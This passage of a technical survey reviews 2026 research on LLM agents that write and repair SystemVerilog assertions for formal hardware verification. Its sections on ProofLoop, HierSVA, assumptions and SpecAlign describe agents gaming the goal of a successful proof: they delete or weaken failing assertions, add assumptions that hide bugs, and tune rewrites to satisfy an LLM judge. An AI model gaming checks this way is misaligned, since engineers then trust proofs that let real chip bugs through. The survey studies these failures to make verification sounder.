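| CIC decimator (a filter) | 53 to 203 | 73.1% to 64.4% | 91.6% |
| automotive block | 59 to 233 | 80.6% to 72.7% | 85.9% |
| floating-point multiplier | 126 to 264 | 64.7% to 82.5% | 92.8% |
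| error-correction block | 312 to 1,258 | 88.9% to 87.9% | 95.2% |

Only the multiplier gained much from the automatic rounds. On the decimator, GPT-5 wrote 150 more assertions, but coverage fell by almost nine points. Adding proofs cannot reduce the amount of logic that a set of proofs uses, so something else must have caused the fall. The denominator of the coverage figure may have grown, as Wang and colleagues found with Jasper, or the agents may have changed earlier assertions or added assumptions that cut off part of the design.

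Human guidance raised coverage on all six designs, usually without increasing the number of assertions. The share of assertions that Jasper proved rose from 81 to 100 percent for the decimator, but only from 49 to 57 percent for the memory scheduler. The scheduler's specification is only a few lines long, so the agents had little to work from. Kumar and colleagues recommend a single automatic round followed by human refinement.

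### ProofLoop: look things up, then prove

ProofLoop, the agent that Mashnoor and colleagues presented in April 2026, first collects information for up to six rounds. It can search the RTL for relevant blocks and query Jasper for the signals that feed into a given signal, or for the clock and reset that a register uses. It then writes assertions and checks them with Jasper, with up to three attempts. If Jasper proves the assertions or times out, ProofLoop checks that they are not vacuous and stops. If Jasper reports an error or a counterexample, ProofLoop edits the assertions and tries again.

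In one test, ProofLoop had to check that the registers of a six-module design clear on reset. Some clear immediately and others at the next clock tick, and a model given only the raw code could not work out which. ProofLoop made 22 queries to find out. Its first answer compared a whole slice of an array with zero, and Jasper rejected the syntax. The agent then wrote out the comparisons one by one, and Jasper proved all five assertions in the second round.

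To find out what each part contributes, Mashnoor and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on 36 designs from FVEval. The model was Qwen3.5-35B, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| version | correct syntax | functionally correct |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 93.7% | 82.0% |
| without searching the RTL | 90.9% | 70.9% |
| without proof feedback | 82.9% | 64.7% |
| without structural queries to Jasper | 80.0% | 58.4% |
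| without any tools | 70.3% | 36.1% |

The researchers describe proof feedback as the largest contributor, but the table shows a bigger loss without the structural queries. The actual losses may also be smaller than the table shows, because its first row is identical to the result for all 192 designs. The model scored 43.2 percent on those 192 without tools, so the 36 designs seem to be harder than average, and the full system might have scored below 82 percent on them.

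ProofLoop's agent was much better at using error messages than at using counterexamples. It corrected 59.3 percent of the syntax failures, but only 20 of the 101 specifications with refuted assertions fully recovered. Even those recoveries need checking, because the agent may restructure an assertion "to match observed behavior". This does little harm on a benchmark with correct RTL, but on a faulty circuit it can turn a correct assertion into one that permits the bug, since ProofLoop has no step for concluding that the RTL is wrong.

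### Two OpenTitan modules

*Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models* (Müller, Jha and colleagues, ISVLSI 2026) limits automatic repair to syntax. The system rewrites the specification as a list of properties, translates these into SVA and replaces the specification's signal names with those in the RTL. It uses only the names from the RTL, to avoid copying the circuit's behaviour. It drops assertions if the model's confidence in the matching names is below 0.7. Jasper then checks the syntax, and by default the model gets one attempt to fix errors. A human interprets the proof results.

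The researchers compared this pipeline, running on GPT-5 mini, with a single prompt to GPT-5 Chat:

| module | method | assertions | compiled | passed, among those that compiled | formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| timer | pipeline | 222 | 66.2% | 49.7% | 67.6% |
| timer | single prompt | 27 | 100% | 24.1% | 36.3% |
| pattern generator | pipeline | 230 | 23.9% | 94.7% | 38.4% |
| pattern generator | single prompt | 65 | 96.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |

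The 94.7 percent pass rate covers only the assertions that compiled, about 55. About 23 percent of all the assertions the pipeline generated for the pattern generator compiled and passed, compared with 48 percent for the single prompt. The pipeline still produced more usable assertions, about 52 against 31, and its advantage on the timer was far larger. Since the two methods used different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pipeline.

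Even repairs that are meant to leave the meaning alone can change it. Müller and colleagues print an example from before and after the name matching and syntax repair. Reduced to one channel and with the same signal name in both versions, it comes to this:

```
before:  $rose(done) |-> ##1 !done
after:   (done && !$past(done)) |-> ##1 !$rose(done)
```

`$rose(done)` is true in a cycle in which `done` has just gone from 0 to 1. The original assertion requires the pulse on `done` to last exactly one cycle. The new version only requires that `done` not rise again in the next cycle. No circuit can violate this, because `done` is already high and cannot rise again until it has fallen. HierSVA, one of the 2026 benchmarks, also found that repair can weaken assertions.

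### One counterexample, three readings

Repair goes wrong so easily because a counterexample does not identify the culprit. Take an assertion on the two-client arbiter that came up earlier:

```
grant0: assert property (ir0 |-> ##2 ack0);
```

The tool refutes it with a run in which both clients make requests for two cycles:

| cycle | ir0 | ir1 | req0 | req1 | ack0 | ack1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
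| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Client 0 makes a request in cycle 1, so the assertion requires a grant in cycle 3, but by then the grant has switched to client 1.

If the specification lets the clients take turns, the assertion is wrong, and adding `!ir1` to the antecedent turns it into the correct `ack_two`. If the rest of the chip never raises both requests at once, the assertion is fine for this chip, but an assumption is missing. If the specification gives client 0 priority, the arbiter has a bug. The trace is the same in all three cases, and the RTL defines only what the arbiter does, so telling them apart requires the specification or the design of the clients.

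### How an assumption hides a bug

An agent whose only goal is a successful proof may add the assumption that the clients never make requests together, `assume property (!(ir0 && ir1))`. The tool then proves `grant0`, but it also applies the assumption to every other assertion in the same run. Suppose the arbiter's last branch contains the fault described earlier, `{~ack0, ack1}` in place of `{~ack0, ~ack1}`. This run then ends with both clients holding the grant:

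| cycle | ir0 | ir1 | req0 | req1 | ack0 | ack1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the assumption, `never_both` would expose the fault. The failing run needs both requests in cycle 1, which the assumption forbids, so the tool ignores that run and proves `never_both` on a broken arbiter. If the clients do sometimes make requests together, the bug ends up in the chip.

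A vacuity check like ProofLoop's doesn't catch this, because `never_both` has no antecedent. A cover property for `ir0 && ir1` does, since the tool reports that no permitted run reaches that condition. An engineer can also assert the assumption on the modules that drive the two requests, where a failure would show that it was unsafe to assume.

Software analysis has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real bug in an Android driver, where a negative number from the user could become a positive limit and cause an overflow. A language model that writes the setup code for an analysis may restrict this number to sensible values, and the analysis then misses the overflow.

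### How the systems decide

Some systems attribute every failure to the same source, either the assertion or the RTL. ProofLoop always edits the assertion. *Learning to Debug* (2025) assumes that the assertions are right and the RTL contains the fault, which it calls the standard debugging assumption. Either rule works on a benchmark built to fit it, but an engineer with a new design doesn't know which one applies.

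The first version of Saarthi mostly repaired assertions, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model could explain a counterexample and leave the decision to the user. In their example, an arithmetic unit returns 1 when instructed to add 3 and 2, and the model's explanation is that the unit may be subtracting. In the 2026 version of Saarthi, one agent extracts the signal values from the trace, another compares the assertion with the specification, a third follows the logic in the RTL, and a fourth checks whether their conclusions agree. If the agents have no solution after three rounds, a human takes over.

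*Knowledge Graphs, the Missing Link in Agentic AI-based Formal Verification* (Viswambharan, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, by four of the same Infineon researchers, that makes the choice explicit. An agent sorts each failure into one of four classes: a bug in the RTL, an assertion that demands too much, a missing assumption, or an incomplete specification. Bugs go into a report for the designers. For the rest, an agent adjusts the assertion or adds an assumption, with at most three attempts. Using GPT-5.2, the system corrected 8 of 9 failing properties on a queue and none of the 48 on six other designs. The paper does not report how often the classification was right. That matters more than the number of corrections, because if the agent mistakes a bug for a missing assumption, the assumption it adds can hide the bug.

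The most encouraging evidence comes from Nvidia's *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025), which uses Jasper to trace a failure backwards and record which earlier signal values caused each later one. A language model then has to give arguments for and against each event being suspicious. In one example, a model without this instruction cleared a faulty signal because its value agreed with the RTL. With the instruction, it checked whether the RTL itself made sense and found the cause.

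On 38 benchmark failures caused by faulty RTL, FVDebug's first suggested fix made the assertion pass in 71.1 percent of cases. Two failures from Nvidia designs, each with more than 550,000 lines of code, are more relevant here because the RTL was correct. An expert had traced one to a counter in the verification code that left out some of the incoming data, and the other to a missing constraint on an input. FVDebug reached essentially the same diagnoses in about four and six minutes. It labeled the second failure a "backpressure mechanism failure", which sounds like a design bug, but it recommended adding the constraint. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it would mistake a real bug for a missing assumption.

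A model has to read the trace correctly before it can weigh the three readings. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight counterexamples to explain. It identified the right signal every time, but only three explanations were fully correct. In longer traces, it sometimes reported the cycle in which signals first diverged instead of the one in which the assertion failed. When the prompt included the failing cycle and described the types of failure more clearly, the model explained six cases correctly. The other two needed hints written for the specific case. The test covered only part of the difficulty, because the failures all came from injected faults and never from wrong assertions.

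The specification can be at fault as well. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), language models wrote assertions for OpenTitan modules. Of the 167 that reached the formal tool, 86 were false alarms that failed even on the reference version of the circuit. A single contradiction between the pattern generator's documentation and its RTL caused 31 of these false alarms. For another module, the documentation describes a one-cycle delay that the circuit does not have. The researchers could discard all 86 automatically because they trusted the reference RTL. A new design has no trusted reference, so someone has to decide whether to correct the documentation or the circuit.

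### What tool makers ship

Synopsys sells a version of the loop as Formal Advisor, also known as GenFV, an add-on to its VC Formal tool. The user supplies the RTL and part of a test plan. Several language models write and revise the assertions, VC Formal checks them, and the user can save good ones in a database of examples for later prompts. *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) is a joint presentation by Synopsys, Nvidia and Google. Google's part describes the agent mode as correcting "basic errors like syntax / tautologies / vacuity", which is a much narrower task than deciding whether a counterexample is a bug.

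Synopsys's productivity figures come from its own presentation, *Addressing Formal Verification Challenges with GenAI Technology and RISC-V Solutions* (Mahadevan and Aneja, 2025), which lists gains of 35 percent, 40 percent and "50+X". The 35 percent represents 9.25 hours saved on one set of verification code, which implies that the job would otherwise have taken about 26 hours. The "50+X" seems to refer to a single complex assertion that took minutes instead of half a day. The feedback in the presentation came from Synopsys's own IP group and two unnamed companies. All three figures measure time saved, not how many assertions were wrong or how many bugs the assertions found.

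Chen and colleagues also include a measure of quality, which Synopsys calculates as

```
Q = 0.4·effectiveness + 0.3·correctness + 0.3·coding style
```

Effectiveness is the degree to which the assertions verify the intended logic, and correctness is the absence of false failures. With the example database, the score rose from 25 to 75 percent on a linked-list queue and from 15 to 61 percent on an arbiter combined with a multiplexer. On a scheduler for PCIe, a standard for connecting components inside computers, the score never exceeded 5 percent. Coding style alone can contribute 30 points, so the scheduler's assertions met almost none of the scoring criteria. Synopsys's presenters concluded that on highly complex designs the tool "struggles to understand verification intent".

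## 2026: how much a set of proven assertions checks

An agent that keeps editing assertions until every proof succeeds can reach that goal by checking less. Suppose a model writes `never_both` and the false `ack_next` for the two-client arbiter, so the tool proves one of the two assertions. Replacing `ack_next` with the correct `ack_two` raises the proven share to 100 percent. Deleting `ack_next` does too, but it leaves only `never_both`, which an arbiter that never grants anything also satisfies.

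AssertionBench and part of FVEval score models by counting proofs, which doesn't distinguish between these two repairs. *HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured several other things, using 342 modules from BaseJump STL, an open-source hardware library used in real chips.

### Proofs, faults and coverage

Twelve language models each received a module's RTL and a statement that it was correct, and each wrote a complete file of assertions in one response. VC Formal then checked the files.

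Many of the modules contain other modules, up to nine levels deep. Proving a deep design in one piece soon becomes too hard, so Nie and colleagues verify child modules before their parents. When the tool verifies a parent module, it takes the proven assertions of each child as assumptions. It also has to prove whatever the child's proofs assumed about the child's inputs. If a larger switch contained the two-client arbiter, for example, the tool could assume `never_both` while verifying the switch. If the arbiter's proofs relied on clients holding their requests until served, the tool would have to prove that the switch holds those requests until they are served.

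These are the averages over the twelve models:

| measure | average | what a high score shows | what it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| modules whose assertions compiled | 67.1% | the tool can read the file | everything about its meaning |
| assertions proven non-vacuously | 82.1% | they are true of this RTL, and their antecedents can occur | statements that are true of any circuit; bugs the model copied |
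| injected faults detected | 70.2% | small changes to the RTL break at least one assertion | missing functions; bugs already in the RTL |
| formal core coverage | 36.2% | the proofs depend on that share of the logic | whether the assertions require the right behaviour |

The rows below the first exclude modules whose assertions did not compile. Kimi K2.6's assertions detected the largest share of faults, 89.0 percent, but compiled for only 64.4 percent of the modules. Claude Opus 4.7's assertions detected 70.5 percent of faults and compiled for 89.2 percent of the modules.

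A full score was possible on every module because Nie and colleagues kept only modules for which their reference assertions left no statement outside the proof cores and detected every eligible fault. They had generated these assertions with a loop of models and formal tools. The eligible faults were those left after they excluded by hand the ones that no assertion could meaningfully detect, and they name this manual step as the benchmark's main limitation.

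The assertions cover 36 percent of the logic but catch 70 percent of the faults, probably because the eligible faults are not spread evenly over the design. A fault outside every proof core cannot make a proven assertion fail, since no proof depends on the logic there, so the detected faults must lie in the covered part. At hierarchy level 8, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro detected every eligible fault with a core coverage of 1.6 percent. Qwen 3.6 Plus did so with a reported coverage of 0.0 percent, so the coverage and detection figures may not always describe the same modules.

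Coverage fell sharply as modules contained more levels of other modules:

| levels below the module | modules | average core coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 75.5% |
| 1 | 61 | 61.0% |
| 2 | 27 | 49.6% |
| 3 | 36 | 48.6% |
| 4 | 25 | 56.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 26.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 10 | 14.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 5.9% |

Coverage clearly declines overall, though it rises again at level 4 and the last figure is based on two modules. That last figure also includes zeros from two of the twelve models, because none of their files compiled at that level. A plausible reason for the decline is that a parent module mostly coordinates its children, so a useful assertion has to relate signals from several modules.

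### Known bugs and false alarms

In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues gave the models faulty RTL and a specification of the correct behaviour. They told the models to follow the specification wherever the RTL disagreed with it, even though the assertion would then fail. The test used 28 module-bug pairs. Another language model had created 21 of the bugs, and the other seven came from the library's history. One of those seven had survived for several years because it affected only versions of a circuit with 4 or 8 memory banks, while production designs used 16.

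Another real bug was in a repeater, which should pass data from side A to side B and from B to A. The faulty version sent everything back to the side it came from. An assertion that no data gets lost would have passed. GLM 5.1 instead kept its own count of the data on its way from A to B, and required side B to offer data exactly when that count was above zero. With shorter signal names:

```
b_out_valid == (count_ab > 0)
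```

All eight of GLM 5.1's assertions held on the correct repeater, and six failed on the faulty one.

Twelve models and 28 pairs make 336 cases. In 211 of them, the assertions compiled and ran on both versions of the module:

| version | at least one assertion failed | no assertion failed |
|---|---|---|
| faulty RTL | 184 | 27 |
| correct RTL | 122 | 89 |

Recall is the share of faulty versions that the assertions flagged, and precision is the share of flagged versions that were really faulty:

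```
recall    = 184 / (184 + 27)  = 184 / 211 = 0.87
precision = 184 / (184 + 122) = 184 / 306 = 0.60
```

The recall is less impressive than it looks, because a file with one assertion that always fails would have a recall of 1. Its precision would be 0.5, since half of the versions are faulty.

Nie and colleagues also combine the two verdicts on each case. If the assertions fail on the faulty version and hold on the correct one, they are aligned with the specification. If they hold on both, they copy the RTL, or at least miss the bug. If any assertion fails on the correct version, the set is broken.

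By this classification, 122 of the 211 sets (58 percent) were broken. At most 27 copied the RTL, since only 27 missed the bug. That leaves 62 to 89 aligned sets, or 18 to 26 percent of the original 336 cases. At least 95 of the 184 detections therefore came from broken sets, and an engineer with a new design could not tell those detections from the useful ones. The classification is strict, though. One false assertion makes a whole file count as broken, even if another assertion in it correctly exposes the bug.

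The newest of the twelve models were current in May 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have appeared since, so these percentages may understate what current models can do. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which had models review RTL directly instead of writing assertions, found the same imbalance. The models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Error rates varied widely between models. On the benchmark's cleaned tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 6 errors in 228 reviews and GPT-4.1 mini made 64. Some verdicts were correct only by luck. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they objected to a valid line and overlooked the reset.

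*Verify the Verifier* defines detection more strictly, to exclude lucky detections. An assertion counts only if it fails on the faulty RTL, the tool proves it on the reference RTL, and a cover property shows that its antecedent can occur in the reference RTL. The researchers inserted 564 bugs into four OpenTitan modules and found 68 that changed the circuit's behaviour during the simulation tests without making any test fail. Their system produced an assertion that met all three conditions for 41 of the 68.

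False alarms have already led some researchers to avoid generated assertions. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a study of RISC-V processors, used handwritten assertions because most of those from published generators for OpenTitan failed or passed "without any trend".

### Strength goes up and down under feedback

Nie and colleagues also let five of the models revise their assertions for up to seven rounds on 40 modules. After each round, the models received the counterexamples, the undetected faults and the logic outside the proof cores. By the final round, the share of proven assertions had risen by an average of 21.1 percentage points over a single response, fault detection by 10.6 points and core coverage by 13.2 points.

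Most of the gain in proofs typically came early, while the other two measures rose and fell. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| round | proven | faults detected | core coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 72.3% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 86.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 80.4% | 58.8% |
| 6 | 87.8% | 97.0% | 61.3% |
| 7 | 90.1% | 81.2% | 50.5% |

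Round 3 was the best by every measure in the table. Keeping the last round instead would have lowered fault detection by 18 points.

Nie and colleagues attribute the swings to how models repair assertions. Models tend to delete or weaken the assertions that fail, which restores the share of assertions that are proven but can remove the condition that would have caught a fault. When they add new assertions to regain coverage, some of those fail and the cycle repeats.

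The share of modules that compiled also changed from round to round, so the detection percentages probably do not always describe the same modules. This may be a simpler explanation for some of the changes in those percentages. In round 1, GPT-5-mini's assertions compiled for 47.5 percent of the modules and detected 95.1 percent of the faults. In round 2, they compiled for 85 percent of the modules and detected 43.2 percent of the faults. The additional modules may have been harder.

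### How common vacuous proofs are

Vacuous proofs were a problem long before language models. *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA* (Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues, COINS 2026) cites older work which found that a significant fraction of properties could pass vacuously in the first formal runs of a new design. According to the paper, a proof can be vacuous because the property's antecedent is unreachable, because the assumptions are careless, or because part of the property has no effect on the result.

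VC Formal looks only for unreachable antecedents. By that test, an average of 2.7 percent of the assertions in HierSVA were vacuous, but an empty assertion can easily pass it. Imperial and Zheng (2026), in *SpecAlign*, print one that a model wrote for a bus controller. Without its reset clause, it reads:

```
@(posedge wb_clk_i) !$isunknown(wb_clk_i)
```

The assertion requires the clock to have a known value when it rises. It has no antecedent, so a check for unreachable antecedents does not flag it. The check also misses `(WVALID && !WREADY) |-> WVALID`, the faulty version of the AXI rule, because that antecedent occurs often.

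Even the narrow kind of vacuity can be common. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, counted vacuous assertions from two systems, AssertionForge and SANGAM, which repairs its assertions with feedback from a formal tool:

| design | system | assertions | vacuous | formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2C | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29%) | 85.9% |
| I2C | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (23%) | 73.4% |
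| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (22%) | 73.5% |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33%) | 70.3% |

They blame signal names that do not exist in the RTL, which keep the antecedent from ever becoming true. The models in HierSVA could read the names in the code, which may explain its much lower rate.

The coverage figures look good despite all these empty proofs, and Mali and Karfa conclude that vacuous assertions inflate them. This can happen in the arbiter, for example, where `both_high` requires `robin` to be 1 whenever both grants are high. To prove it, the tool has to show that the two grants are never high together. This proof uses the same logic as the proof of `never_both`, and all of that logic counts as covered, although the proof establishes nothing about `robin`.

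Qayyum and colleagues propose keeping a record for every generated assertion. If the tool proves the assertion, the record includes whether the proof passed several vacuity checks. If the tool refutes it, the record includes whether the assertion or the design is more likely to be wrong. An engineer or a program then uses the record to accept, repair or reject the assertion.

### Injected faults as a test of the assertions

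Fault injection exposes empty assertions that pass a vacuity check, because an assertion that no circuit can violate never detects a fault, whatever its antecedent or coverage. *AssertLLM2* applies fault injection to 83 complete designs with an average of 2,888 lines of code. In its main setting, a model receives only the specification. The benchmark checks the model's assertions on the correct RTL, then tests those that hold on 20 faulty versions, each with one bug. A formal equivalence check has already removed changes that don't affect the circuit's behaviour.

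| model | assertions proven, per design | cone of influence | proof core | bugs caught | bugs caught, three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 of 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 22 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 of 18 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
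| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 13 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The gap between the two coverage columns comes from shallow assertions, whose proofs need only a small part of the logic in their cones. Even high core coverage does not guarantee that the assertions will catch bugs. On PRESENT, an encryption circuit, both kinds of coverage were nearly complete, but the assertions caught only a moderate share of the bugs.

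With Gemini 2.5 Pro, merging three runs almost doubled the number of bugs caught, so different runs evidently catch different bugs. Merging also leaves about three times as many assertions to check.

The best single-run result, 11.7 percent, is far below the 70.2 percent in HierSVA, but the tasks are very different. Nie and colleagues showed the models correct RTL, one module at a time, and excluded faults that assertions could not meaningfully detect. In AssertLLM2, the models had to anticipate bugs in a whole design from its specification. The quality of the specification also matters. For a trigonometric unit, cone-of-influence coverage was 75.6 percent with the benchmark's cleaned-up specification and 37.2 percent with the original.

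Fault injection can also steer the repair of assertions, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues show. Their system injects 20 faults per round and calculates

```
kill rate = faults detected / (faults injected − invalid faults)
```

If the assertions detect fewer than 85 percent of the faults, the model receives the undetected ones and strengthens the assertions. Unlike a counterexample, which the model can resolve by deleting the assertion, this feedback discourages deletion because removing an assertion can't raise the detection rate. On six of seven designs, the system reached 90 to 100 percent within two rounds.

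The exception was a memory controller, which stayed at 36.8 percent after four rounds. Some of its faults changed timing settings, and their effects did not appear within the cycles the tool explored. On two serial-interface designs, the surviving faults altered only delay annotations, which the formal tool ignores. An undetected fault can therefore mean that the assertions are weak, the search was too short or the fault was harmless, and someone has to find out which before asking for stronger assertions.

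### When assertions copy the bug

Injecting faults tests whether assertions detect changes to the RTL, but it does not test whether the original RTL was correct. If a model bases its assertions on incorrect behaviour in the code, they will pass on the original design and fail on mutations that change that behaviour.

Mali and Karfa give a small example. In a 4-bit ripple-carry adder, the carry out of each full adder should be 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. They joined two of the terms with "and" instead of "or":

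```
correct:  (A & B) | (B & Cin) | (A & Cin)
faulty:   (A & B) | ((B & Cin) & (A & Cin))
```

The faulty expression reduces to `A & B`, so a carry never passes through a position where only one of the two numbers has a 1. For 1 + 3, the adder returns 0 instead of 4. A language model wrote 14 assertions from this code. When Mali and Karfa checked them against the correct adder, the tool proved only 5. The model had no specification, but anyone who knows what an adder does could have spotted the error.

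The 2023 AutoSVA2 finding that GPT-4 can write correct assertions from faulty RTL therefore holds for some bugs but not others. *CHARGE* traces some of the bugs its assertions missed to the same cause. In one faulty module, the code lacked a transition from one state to another, so the model left the second state out of its list of valid successors to the first.

The small number of copies in HierSVA suggests that a specification helps, but it doesn't help reliably. In AssertLLM2's second setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the specification and RTL with five bugs. On PRESENT and a signal-processing circuit, the assertions caught more of the bugs than assertions written with the correct RTL. Presumably the model detected where the code and the specification disagreed and wrote assertions about those places. On two larger designs, the openMSP430 microcontroller and a coprocessor called xgate,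 the faulty code made the results much worse. AssertLLM2 suggests that faults are harder to locate in a large design, so the model may treat the code's behaviour as intended.

*Verify the Verifier* limits the damage by restricting what the model can take from the code. One model compares simulation traces with the specification, without access to the RTL. A second model writes the assertions. It gets a short excerpt of the code with the comments removed, and may use it for signal names and for conditions that limit when a requirement applies, but must take the required behaviour from the specification. The researchers ask the first model which behaviours do not match the specification. They avoid asking whether a behaviour is legal, because that encourages a model to find an interpretation that makes it legal.

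### A model as judge of the specification

If the specification is the standard, comparing each assertion with it is more direct. In SpecAlign, a language model translates each assertion into an English sentence. GPT-5 then classifies the sentence three times as supported by the specification, contradicted by it or neither, and SpecAlign takes the majority label. The alignment score is the fraction of assertions labelled as supported.

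Imperial and Zheng compared these labels with Jasper's verdicts on correct RTL:

| label | proven | refuted |
|---|---|---|
| supported | 55 | 23 |
| contradicted | 46 | 43 |
| open | 51 | 63 |

According to the judge, the specification supported only 55 of the 152 proven assertions (36 percent) and contradicted 46. Imperial and Zheng take those 46 as evidence that proofs overstate quality. Such an assertion may be true of the circuit but too narrow, or it may be empty, like the one about the clock.

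However, 23 of the 78 assertions that the judge labelled as supported failed on the correct RTL, and Imperial and Zheng count these as the judge's errors. The labels also depend on the judge's instructions. The prompt printed in the paper allows only two answers and tells the model to choose "supported" when it is uncertain, although the method has a third label for uncertain cases.

SpecAlign also uses the labels to improve assertions. It tells a model what contradicts the specification, has it rewrite the assertion and asks the judge again, up to three times. The starting assertions came from AssertionForge:

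| design | stage | supported | contradicted | open | alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APB interface | before | 8 | 148 | 286 | 0.02 |
| APB interface | after | 66 | 0 | 376 | 0.15 |
| UART | before | 21 | 142 | 162 | 0.06 |
| UART | after | 92 | 6 | 227 | 0.28 |

The contradictions almost disappeared, but on the APB interface only 58 of the 148 became supported assertions, and the other 90 moved to "open". The same judge provides both the criticism and the final score, so a model can improve its score by learning what the judge accepts. Running the rewritten assertions through Jasper would have checked them independently, but Imperial and Zheng report only the judge's labels for them.

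Handwritten reference properties also need checking. CHARGE's developers found three errors in a public collection of handwritten properties for known hardware bugs. In two cases, the property used the same-cycle arrow instead of the next-cycle arrow, a mistake that language models often make.

### One misreading in both the circuit and its assertions

Language models increasingly write the RTL as well. Suppose a specification for the two-client arbiter includes the rule "priority passes to the other client after a tie", and a model misreads this to mean that priority switches after every grant. If it writes both the circuit and the assertions from this misreading, the tool proves every assertion. The assertions may also be non-vacuous, cover the whole circuit and catch every injected fault, even though the arbiter wrongly switches priority after grants without a tie.

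This risk is realistic because misreadings are common. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) attributes most errors, apart from those caused by a lack of specialised RTL knowledge, to misinterpreted specifications. Ambiguous descriptions account for many of them.

No study here measures how often two misreadings coincide for circuits and assertions, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measures this for formal specifications of software. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25 percent of cases on one benchmark and 10 percent on another. Writing the two in different formal languages reduced this to 22 and 6 percent. A second attempt by the same model is therefore a useful check, but far from independent.

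In November 2026, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, turned the order around and used assertions to settle ambiguities before any RTL exists. Their main example is a circuit that divides one whole number by another. The original description does not state that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. For 100 divided by 7, a quotient of 14 with remainder 2 satisfies `dividend == quotient * divisor + remainder`, but so does 13 with remainder 9. The system works in four steps:

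1. A model writes assertions from the specification, including `(divisor != 0) |-> (remainder < divisor)`.
2. It translates them back into English and adds them to the specification.
3. It writes the RTL from the extended specification, and a formal tool checks the RTL against the assertions.
4. If an assertion fails, the model decides whether the RTL, the specification or the assertion is at fault and corrects it.

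In the divider, step 3 exposed an error that the extra requirements had not prevented. The model had cut the partial remainder down to the divisor's width, and the counterexample led it to extend the divisor instead.

Tan and colleagues generated ten circuits for each of five difficult tasks and counted the different behaviours they showed in simulation. With the original specification, the circuits showed four to nine behaviours per task, and zero to six of the ten passed the benchmark's own tests. With the extended specification, the number of behaviours fell to one to three per task. After one round of corrections, all ten circuits for each task behaved alike and passed.

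Agreement between the ten circuits is not by itself evidence that they are correct, because all ten started from the same assertions, and a misreading in those assertions could have led them to the same wrong behaviour. The benchmark's tests, which the model did not write, rule this out for the five tasks.

Results on larger designs were less complete. The table shows the share of circuits that passed the independent checks on a single attempt, for tasks from a floating-point unit and from the OR1200 processor:

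| model | design | original specification | with assertions | with assertions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | floating-point unit | 5.6% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | OR1200 | 12.2% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | floating-point unit | 12.2% | 22.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OR1200 | 31.6% | 45.9% | 62.6% |

The corrections helped more when the model had the clearer, extended specification. For DeepSeek-V4 on OR1200, they added 5.9 points with the original specification and 10.9 with the extended one. On the floating-point unit, they added nothing with the original specification.

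Even with the full method, more than a third of GPT-5.4's circuits for OR1200 failed the independent checks. Some of them may have satisfied every assertion the model wrote for them. Tan and colleagues do not report how many did, although that number would directly measure how often the same misreading affects both the circuit and its assertions.

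## Late 2025 and 2026: helper assertions for properties the tool cannot prove alone

An assertion can match the specification, pass a vacuity check and catch injected faults, yet the tool may still run out of time and return only a bounded proof. Engineers then look for helper assertions that rule out impossible states. Since late 2025, several groups have used language models to find them. The tool must prove every helper too, so a model's mistakes waste time but cannot lead to a false proof.

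### A true assertion that fails induction

The assertion that illustrated IC3 earlier is a small example. It requires the two-client arbiter to hand the grant from client 0 to a waiting client 1:

```
hand_over: assert property ((req1 && ack0) |=> ack1);
```

It is true but fails the inductive step, which can start from unreachable states. The antecedent holds in four combinations of requests and grants (`robin` has no effect in any of them):

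| req0 | req1 | ack0 | ack1 | next ack0 | next ack1 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds |
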